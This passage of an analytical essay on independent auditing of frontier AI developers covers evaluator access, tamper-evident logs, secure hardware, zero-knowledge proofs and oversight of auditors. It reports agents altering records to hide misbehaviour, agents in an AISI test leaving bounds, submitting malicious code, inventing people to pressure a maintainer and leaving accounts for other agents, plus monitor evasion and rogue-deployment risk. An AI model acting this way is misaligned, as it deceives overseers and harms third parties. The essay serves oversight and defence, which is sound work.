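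### The critics and METR's defence

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which investigators start after the wreckage has been destroyed and have only days to read the documents (Fortune, 2026).

The part about wreckage is too harsh, since OpenAI kept the model and eventually supplied most of the transcripts, but the rest is fair. Air accident investigators take charge of the flight recorders themselves, and the airline doesn't choose which week of flights they can examine.

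The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a description of what an outside investigation would need, which METR published shortly before its work at OpenAI began. METR said outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. METR got less access than this at OpenAI. Its staff spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually got nearly complete transcripts, but they could run only the model that played the minor part, and the causes of the behaviour in training were out of scope.

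METR argues in its defence that outsiders have to keep good relations with companies to be invited at all. Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh process might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request.

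This is unusually candid, but it also confirms that unpaid evaluators face pressure. The repeat visits support both sides. OpenAI didn't have to invite the investigators back, and each return visit greatly improved their findings. But if OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been based on less than a third of the activity, and the investigators would not have known that agents had altered some of the records.

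OpenAI never held some of the evidence. Hugging Face analysed its own systems and counted about 17,600 automated actions, The Decoder reports. It also said it cut off the agents' access on July 13, which matches the transcripts. OpenAI's 37-page report contained almost no technical evidence and left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents, according to Forlini, while Hugging Face published lines of code and records from its systems. An investigator is in a much stronger position when two organisations keep separate records of the same events.

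### How many records to check

An auditor who can't read everything can read a random sample. If 7% of the records are visibly altered, the chance that any one record is sound is 0.93. The chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one altered record is

1 − 0.93³⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

A small sample is therefore good at revealing a common problem, but much worse at revealing a rare one. For a large set of records, the figures are:

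| Share of records altered | Chance that 30 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 89% | 42 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The calculation is worthless if the developer picks the sample, because the developer can leave out the altered records. To prevent this, the developer should first seal a numbered list of all its records. The auditor should then draw numbers at random, so that the developer can't know beforehand which records will be checked.

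Checking a sample of records also fails if the alterations can't be detected. If a reader recognises only half of the altered records, the chance of finding one in a sample of 30 falls from 89% to 66%, and it falls to zero if the reader recognises none. The false entries that the investigators found at OpenAI were small and obvious once they looked for them, but their first search for deception missed them. The investigators found the entries only on the third visit and couldn't rule out that subtler ones remained.

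### Signed logs held by an outsider

The cheapest improvement is a log that people can add to but can't change without leaving evidence. It could work like this:

1. Before each run, the test software records a run number, the settings and a hash of the model.
2. During the run, it adds an entry for every action. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing or removing one breaks the chain from that point on.
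3. The software signs each entry with a secret digital key, which shows where the entry came from.
4. It immediately sends the hash and signature to an outsider, such as the auditor, who adds the time from a separate clock.
5. Later, the developer shows the auditor the full log. The auditor recalculates the hashes and compares them with the ones received during the test.

An outsider must also hold a copy, because a developer with the only one could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. The hashes don't disclose what the entries contain, so the developer doesn't have to reveal any secrets during the test. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to detect forged website certificates.

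The seals would take up very little storage. A hash typically takes up 32 bytes and a signature 64, so sealing each of the 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board separately would require about 115 megabytes, less than many phone apps.

Such a log would have given the investigators at OpenAI exact times and let them check whether anyone had deleted messages before July 20. They could not have used it to check whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, because a signed log preserves false entries as well as true ones. The log also cannot show a run on another machine with the logging switched off, so an auditor would have to look for that in other records, such as those of computing use.

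The logging software must also be out of reach of the model being tested. METR argued in October 2026 that, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. A test of a capable agent should therefore send its log to a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not allow old ones to be edited.

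### Secure hardware

A log records what the test software reported, but an auditor may also want proof of which software ran. Some chips can provide this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) proposed using it for AI tests in *Attestable Audits*. In outline, such a test has these steps:

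1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test program, and both inspect it.
2. The chip loads the program into the sealed area and calculates its hash.
3. The chip signs this hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The signed statement is an attestation.
4. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. If the hash is right, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions.
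5. The program runs the test and issues a signed result that includes the score and hashes of the weights and questions.

The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. This would also prevent the leak that occurs when a closed model answers secret questions on its developer's servers. Users could later ask for an attestation that a service runs the weights that were tested. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

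A chip's secure mode can run a model with little loss of speed. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, tested models with up to 70 billion parameters on a chip widely used for AI. The secure mode slowed them by less than 7% for most typical requests, and the largest models hardly slowed down at all.

The main weakness is physical access. In 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from secure processors and forge attestations, in an attack called TEE.fail. They had to attach a device to the machine, which is hard for a distant hacker but easy for a developer with its own data centre. The auditor or a neutral company should therefore host the hardware when the developer might cheat.

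Even a genuine attestation proves only that a particular program ran with particular inputs. The program might contain a mistake, the questions might be poor, or the developer might have run the test ten times in private and attested only the best result. Agents are harder to test this way than question-answering models, because much of what an agent does happens on computers outside the sealed area.

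### Zero-knowledge proofs

Mathematical proofs can replace some of the trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, so it can show that a model with particular weights gave a certain answer while keeping those weights hidden. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

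The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test questions and produces proofs that the committed weights gave the model's answers. Anyone can check the proofs against the commitment, the questions and the answers. The developer can combine the proofs into a statement that, for example, the committed model got 82% of a public test right.

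Checking is quick because the checker doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. In simplified form, many of these systems turn the calculation into two polynomials that are identical only if every step is correct, and the checker compares them at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so with a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, an incorrect calculation has at most about a 3 in 10³³ chance of passing.

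Producing the proof takes the most computation. South and colleagues worked with models far smaller than today's chatbots. zkLLM, another system from 2024, took up to about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

Anthropic published a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it proves that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens a second on a single H100 chip. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so its answers are easier to prove than its size suggests. The overhead is still 70 to 95 times what ordinary use requires, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

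That takes too much computation for everyday conversations but is practical for many tests. At 110 tokens a second, 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take one chip about two and a half hours. If the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident averaged five million tokens each and the speed stayed the same, they would take one chip almost two years, or 100 chips about a week.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. They would be useful for an AAL-4 audit, which assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this technology, but it released the code, so others can look for flaws.

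Like an attestation, a proof doesn't show whether the questions were good or had leaked, or whether the developer discarded runs with worse results. Language models usually produce text partly at random, so a developer could generate many answers to a question and provide a proof for only the best one. The auditor can prevent this by fixing the source of randomness and the number of attempts in advance.

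### Detecting a swapped model

A company could pass a test with one model and secretly serve another. It might do this to save money, for instance by switching to a compressed version that stores each weight less precisely. Someone other than the developer may be responsible, since many customers reach a model through another company's service. Anthropic gives the examples of a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user.

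The simplest check is to send the same questions many times to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. This usually catches a crude swap, but it can miss a lightly compressed version or a service that uses a different model for only some of its answers. Comparing word probabilities is more sensitive, but many services don't reveal them.

A service might also recognise the auditor's account and behave well only for that account. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. Auditors should therefore send some of their questions through ordinary customer accounts.

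*TOPLOC* describes a method in which the service records small fingerprints of a model's internal activations as the model writes. The fingerprints are made with a locality-sensitive hash, which stays similar when the numbers are similar. An ordinary hash would change completely because different chips round numbers slightly differently. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the fingerprints. *TOPLOC* reports that this takes a fraction of the original computation, partly because a model can read a finished text all at once but has to write it one token at a time. In the researchers' own tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

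Those results don't show how well it would resist someone who knew the method and tried to beat it. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed a rival system called CommitLLM with the company LambdaClass, argues that statistical fingerprints can be fooled and that zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation for real services. CommitLLM is a compromise for open-weight models. The provider commits to what it did, and an auditor can check it afterwards. As with any spot check, its value depends on the auditor waiting until the provider has committed to its answers before choosing which ones to check.

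Fingerprints are harder to use with closed models because the checker needs the weights. An auditor with secure access could check them inside the developer's systems, or the developer could publish a commitment to the weights with each release and the auditor could confirm that it matches the model in the test. But companies often change a model between the test and the release. A hash can show that the two files differ, but not whether the difference is a corrected typing error or a new ability, so the auditor would have to repeat at least part of the test.

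## What the auditor may publish

The contract that gives an auditor access usually limits what it can publish. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to disclose its findings. METR did publish a report on the two models in March 2023, presumably with the companies' consent. Evaluators have better terms now, but developers still control much of what evaluators can publish.

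### Four rights that are easy to confuse

Suppose a developer says its monitoring software catches "nearly all" attempts by its AI agents to copy confidential files. An auditor stages 200 attempts and writes in its draft report that the monitor missed 50 of them, or 25%. Most of the misses involved one trick, which the auditor describes in an appendix. The contract may give the developer any of these rights before publication:

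| Right | How the developer uses it | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting facts | It points out that the monitor was off for maintenance during 10 of the missed attempts, and the auditor checks and agrees | The monitor missed 40 of 190 attempts, mostly because of one trick, which the appendix describes |
| Redacting secrets | It removes the appendix | The same figures, without the details of the trick |
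| Approving the report | It refuses to sign off until the auditor changes the wording | The monitor caught most attempts, and the developer is improving it |
| Blocking publication | It says no | Nothing, so people go on believing "nearly all" |

The correction makes the report more accurate, and the auditor still decides whether to accept it. The redaction hides the trick from anyone who might copy it but leaves the finding intact. The approved version is true, since the monitor caught 79% of the attempts, but few readers would guess from it that about one attempt in five got through.

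In practice these rights overlap. A developer that can withhold approval indefinitely can block the report, and an auditor who knows this may soften the draft before sending it. A right to redact can also let the developer suppress the findings if the contract defines secrets loosely. For example, the auditor's count of 40 misses is non-public until the auditor publishes it, so a developer with the right to remove all non-public information could remove the count.

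For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could redact "any non-public information" from the post. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

### What the companies promised and what they sought

In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

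Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, according to Stan's summary of the Reuters report. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, one of the two people said. The summary mentions no similar progress at OpenAI.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said firms that are new to its models need its approval before they publish, at least until they understand the models better. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

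OpenAI's reply describes a right to redact, which is compatible with editorial independence if OpenAI uses it narrowly. Anthropic's sign-off for new firms is a right to approve what they publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm may well misunderstand a model, but a right to correct facts would let Anthropic fix the errors. If the sign-off applies to Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic pays to evaluate it, the evaluator with the strongest commercial reason to please Anthropic also needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

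Anthropic's description of its older partnerships is also incomplete. METR, which was not a new firm, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October under terms that let Anthropic veto the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the two sides may have agreed the terms before the September promises.

The companies also worried that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that people in the talks discussed banning evaluators from working at two labs at once and having lab employees watch them work. Supervision might stop someone from copying a file, but it would also show the company what the evaluators were looking into, and staff might not speak frankly in interviews with a colleague present. METR already restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, which protects secrets without supervision.

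### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best working example of a compromise. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and dealt with the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company that uses them. The process went roughly like this:

1. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought. They also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally.
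2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could make public.
4. METR wrote the public report, over which the companies had no editorial control.

*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's copy of METR's announcement, describes the private reports and the approval of evidence. It also mentions six key findings on what harmful actions agents could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity.

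The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

That conclusion was unflattering to the companies, so their control over the evidence didn't stop METR from publishing bad news. Reporting on four companies together probably made it easier for each of them to agree. The drawback is that a customer or regulator can't tell from a conclusion about AI companies in general which company has the worst problem.

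The same division of rights worked less well in November, when METR assessed only Anthropic. METR could again publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the control over "key findings" that Amodei had promised evaluators, but only in a literal sense.

How much readers lose from such cuts depends on the evidence. If the evidence clearly supports one conclusion, a summary from a trusted auditor is nearly as good as the evidence itself. But METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

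### Making the redactions visible

The simplest remedy is a redaction statement, in which the auditor says whether the developer removed anything important. The November assessment opens with one, and METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. In its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

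A good statement would also tell readers whether the redacted evidence was reassuring or worrying. Suppose an auditor has five reassuring pieces of evidence and five worrying ones, and the developer redacts four of the worrying ones as trade secrets. Readers then see five reassuring pieces and only one worrying one. Knowing that four pieces are missing helps them a little, but knowing that all four made the auditor more worried would help much more, and saying so would rarely reveal a secret.

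A redaction statement also doesn't cover evidence that nobody tried to publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on internal tests and other non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out.

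An auditor who has read both versions of a company's report can at least compare them. METR's March review of Anthropic's sabotage report covered the passages redacted from the public version. Anthropic had said publicly that its speed-up had not reached a factor of two, and in November METR could reveal how close the company's private estimate came to that figure. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic also said in its private report, though, that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

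#### Fuller versions for a few readers

An auditor can also write more than one version of the report. In the monitor example, the public could get the miss rate, the company's board could also get a description of the trick, and a regulator could get the transcripts as well. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR's 2025 post *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* similarly proposed that companies could share sensitive information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Financial auditing already works roughly like this. Investors read a short opinion, and the auditor's working papers stay confidential, but inspectors can demand to see them.

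This helps only if someone outside the company gets the fuller version. In November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on December 4, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

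Anthropic may have doubted that a parliamentary committee, which is not a regulator, could keep the report secret. But the same letter praises Anthropic's work with the UK AI Security Institute, which routinely handles sensitive information about AI models. Letting a few of the institute's staff read the full report would be an obvious compromise.

US lawmakers have had similar trouble. Rep. Casar's office sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about three cybersecurity incidents, the first of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office complained that the company had not provided the information that members of Congress had requested, and asked whether it would publish METR's findings on the incidents in full, and by what date. The lawmakers put this question to Anthropic rather than METR, which suggests that they saw publication as Anthropic's decision.

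#### Audit cards

Even an unredacted report can mislead if it leaves out how the audit was done. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard summary with six headings. For the imaginary monitor, a card might read:

- **Auditor identity.** A nonprofit with four staff on the project, one of whom left the developer two years ago.
- **Scope.** Attempts by agents to copy confidential files. The auditor did not test other kinds of sabotage.
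- **Methodology.** 200 staged attempts, of which the auditor excluded 10 because the monitor was off.
- **Access.** Three weeks with the live monitor, but no access to its code.
- **Process integrity.** The developer could redact secrets but not change conclusions. It removed the appendix on the trick.
- **Review.** Two outside experts read the full version.

Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important background of this kind, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and the access they had. A fixed list of headings makes such gaps easier to notice, because an auditor has to fill in each heading or leave it visibly blank. However, the card can't replace missing evidence, and a developer with the right to approve the report can probably edit the card too.

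### Secrets and selective disclosure

Some redactions are clearly justified. A description of how to get past a monitor could help an attacker, or end up in the training data of a future model. Computer security researchers customarily give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish the details. A similar rule would suit many AI findings, though some, such as help with making a biological weapon, should never be published.

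Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what readers need to judge the risk. A person who knew about past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The overlap was probably unavoidable in the November assessment, because METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and good evidence about that is likely to help competitors speed up theirs. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore plausible, and it is partly a safety reason, since faster rivals would make it harder to slow the race. But a company could give the same reason for redacting evidence that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

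Medicine has good evidence of what can happen when people with a stake in a result influence what gets published. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 FDA-registered trials with what journals published. The FDA considered 38 positive, and journals published all but one. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. Doctors who relied on the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. Drug companies may not deserve all the blame, because journals also prefer positive results.

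### Would stricter terms drive developers away?

Developers don't have to let auditors in, and the investigators who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack said they worried about discouraging future invitations. According to PulseAugur, METR's 2025 post raised the worse possibility that disclosure could give developers a reason not to look for risks.

An auditor that asks the developer for nothing can publish without its permission. Of the 15 model evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three involved no company. All three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen whose weights anyone can download. Without the developers' cooperation, METR couldn't see how they trained the models or used them internally.

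The record so far suggests that developers will accept more freedom for auditors than they first propose. Four rival companies took part in the Frontier Risk Report without control over its conclusions. After it came out, OpenAI invited METR to investigate an embarrassing incident, and Anthropic gave METR desks in its offices. But the companies could always withhold their own non-public evidence, so nobody knows how many would accept an auditor who made the final decision on that too.

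A reasonable contract would let the developer correct factual errors by a deadline and redact the kinds of secrets listed in the contract, but not approve or block the report. A neutral person would settle disputes. Both sides should sign the contract before the test, when neither knows whether the result will be flattering.

Auditors should also announce an audit before it starts. Medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began refusing to publish trials that had not been publicly registered at the outset. If people know about an audit, they will ask what happened to the report, which makes it harder for the company to suppress.

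## Who checks the auditor

An auditor with good access and freedom to publish can still be careless, biased or wrong. If a second body checks the auditor, someone has to check that body too, and so on.

The chain of checkers can be short. If an auditor misses one serious flaw in five and an equally fallible second team repeats the work, only 1 in 25 gets past both. A third team would cut that to 1 in 125. Each team costs about as much as the last but finds fewer new flaws. This assumes that the teams make unrelated mistakes. If they all use the same faulty test, the extra teams add almost nothing. A checker should therefore have different methods and loyalties from the auditor, even if it is no more skilled.

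### How other fields check their auditors

Other industries mostly use some mixture of five methods:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised body examines an auditor's staff and methods, and can withdraw its approval | An auditor that can do good work may still do a bad audit |
| Re-performance | Someone else repeats a sample of the auditor's work | The second team needs the same access |
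| Peer review | Another audit firm examines the auditor's work | Firms may go easy on each other |
| Liability | People who relied on a careless audit can sue | It works only after the harm |
| Public register | Anyone can look up who did an audit and how their earlier ones turned out | Somebody has to look |

Re-performance has the best evidence, because it was part of the system that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. Peer review has a worse record. Before 2002 the big American accounting firms reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen's quality controls a clean report shortly after Enron went bankrupt.

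Liability can be expensive for a big audit firm. PwC paid $335 million in 2019 to settle a US regulator's claims over its audits of Colonial Bank, which had failed ten years earlier. Most AI evaluators could not pay anything close to that. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who fear lawsuits, including from the developer, would refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, but warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable.

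Medical laboratories in the United States also have to pass proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it already knows. An oversight body could similarly ask anyone who wants to audit frontier models to find a hidden objective planted in a model, as Marks and colleagues asked their teams to do. The advantage is that the examiner knows the right answer, which nobody does in a real audit. An auditor who fails the test probably shouldn't certify models, though one who passes might still miss a flaw that nobody planted.

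### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Most proposals for an AI "auditor of auditors" take the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as their model. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accountants' self-regulation had failed. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers pay the fees that fund it.

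It has four main powers:

- **Registration.** A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States.
- **Standards.** The PCAOB writes the rules for how auditors gather evidence and stay independent.
- **Inspection.** It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.
- **Discipline.** It can fine a firm, bar individuals or cancel a registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty up to then, after staff had shared answers to training exams and the firm had misled investigators about it.

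Inspectors pick some audits because they look risky and others at random. They review each audit by reading the auditor's working papers and questioning the team, without repeating all of the work. They look mainly for cases in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. They found this in 34% of the audits they inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

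Accounts may be right even if the auditor did too little to confirm them, and the inspectors deliberately choose difficult audits, so these rates don't mean that two in five companies published false accounts. The figures are still uncomfortable, because financial auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards and more than twenty years of inspections. There is no reason to expect AI auditors to do better at first.

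Inspections seem to help. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests they trusted the numbers more.

The PCAOB has also had some serious failures:

- **Leaks.** Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and its staff went back over the paperwork for some of them. The lists came from people who worked or had worked at the PCAOB, and one of them hoped for a job at KPMG. This is the same problem as a leaked test question, one level up.
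- **Slow action.** In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a registered firm, for sham audits that affected more than 1,500 company filings. The PCAOB had inspected the firm, but that had not stopped it.
- **Blocked access.** China kept the inspectors out for more than a decade. It relented in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. Seven of the first eight audits that the PCAOB reported on had serious deficiencies.
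- **Politics.** The SEC removed one chair in 2021 and pushed out another in 2025. The House of Representatives also voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB, though the Senate dropped the idea.

The PCAOB also keeps some of its findings secret. Its reports don't name the companies whose audits went wrong, and criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

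### Proposals for AI

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They argued that audits alone would probably not hold AI developers to account, and called for an audit oversight board and standards for auditors.

In the same year, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, for which they catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations connected with algorithmic auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10. Their six recommendations included making companies disclose the main findings of audits, so that other experts could review them, and formally evaluating auditors and "potentially" accrediting them. The survey came out before ChatGPT and covered auditors of algorithms in general, so it is a weak guide to what frontier evaluators think now.

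Brundage and colleagues make a more definite proposal for a nonprofit that would set standards, inspect and accredit auditors, and fine them or revoke their accreditation for serious violations. A government would give final approval to the standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than government does and, they hope, move faster. Several governments could each appoint and remove board members, so that no one government could easily control it. Many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

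They want the body to find measures of audit quality that are hard to game. One candidate is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and another is to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The second needs some care. Suppose two auditors each read the same 100 transcripts and each flag 10 as misaligned. If they agree on 90 of the transcripts, that sounds excellent, but two people flagging 10 at random would agree on about 82. The usual correction, called Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

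(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

In this example, the two auditors flagged 15 transcripts between them but agreed on only 5. High agreement doesn't prove that an audit is good, because auditors with the same training and friends may share blind spots.

There are also too few AI audits to copy the PCAOB's method exactly. METR published only five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year. If one in five were badly flawed, an inspector who examined a single review in depth would have an 80% chance of picking a sound one. Repeating a small, randomly chosen part of every audit would probably work better.

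Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate for auditors covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity or alignment. Organisations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and their quality controls. People without a certificate could still work on audits in limited roles. Until any of this exists, Brundage and colleagues ask companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public reports on audit quality at least every quarter.

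The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by an industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. This would address both auditors' incentives and their competence. But the fee would be opt-in, so the developers most in need of an audit might not join. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is a problem for a proposal that lets a federal body choose the auditor.

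Some US state bills would have the state license private checkers, usually called independent verification organisations. An early example is California's SB 813, introduced in 2025. Its original version would have had the attorney general license the checkers, and given developers they certified a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Such a defence encourages developers to seek certification, and even more strongly to look for the most lenient checker. It also weakens lawsuits as a separate check. The state could withdraw a bad checker's licence, but it would need its own inspectors to find out that the checker was bad.

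Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry standards body even before Amodei called for joint work on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Such a body would understand the technology and wouldn't have to wait for a law. But self-regulation by accountants did not prevent Enron, and this arrangement could be even weaker, because the audited companies would write the rules. It would be more useful for technical matters, such as a common log format, than for deciding which auditors are good enough.

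### When evaluators make mistakes

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why auditors need checks. On July 28, 2026, AISI security staff noticed data leaving one of the institute's test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a cybersecurity test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

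AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's own decisions made the models' actions possible. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and admits that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had set up live monitoring, so the activity went on for up to three days before the alarm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The mistake matters for the scores too, because a test with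 misleading instructions may not measure the intended ability.

AISI investigated the incident itself and in October published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did (AISI, 2026). Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Two separate investigations are better than one, but AISI has a reason to emphasise the model's behaviour and Anthropic has a reason to emphasise the test's design. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still working out the scope. METR's list of publications up to November 5 does not include this review.

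AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A different mistake affected AISI's next big cyber result. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, but that a setup error had given them more initial access than intended. AISI deserves credit for disclosing the error, but the extra access makes it harder to tell how much of the models' success was due to their ability. A second team could settle the question by rerunning the test with the right settings.

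The public also learned of the theft of METR's key and the later probing of its systems from METR itself. Outsiders have to take its word that the attackers got nothing sensitive, just as they would with a developer.

All three organisations behind these accounts were fairly open about what went wrong. But METR argues that developers should let outsiders investigate serious incidents, and evaluators should accept the same rule. The difficulty is finding a suitable investigator. If METR and AISI took turns reviewing each other, the arrangement would resemble the accountants' peer review. A security firm that does no AI evaluation could investigate a stolen key well and would have less reason to be lenient.

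### Governments as the check

A government institute seems well suited to checking private auditors because it doesn't need their business, can handle secrets, and has technical staff who could repeat a test. However, the two leading institutes both had trouble with independence in the autumn of 2026.

The British institute depends on companies choosing to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it has no legal power to require access. In September, Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, the first time the institute had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising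 AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

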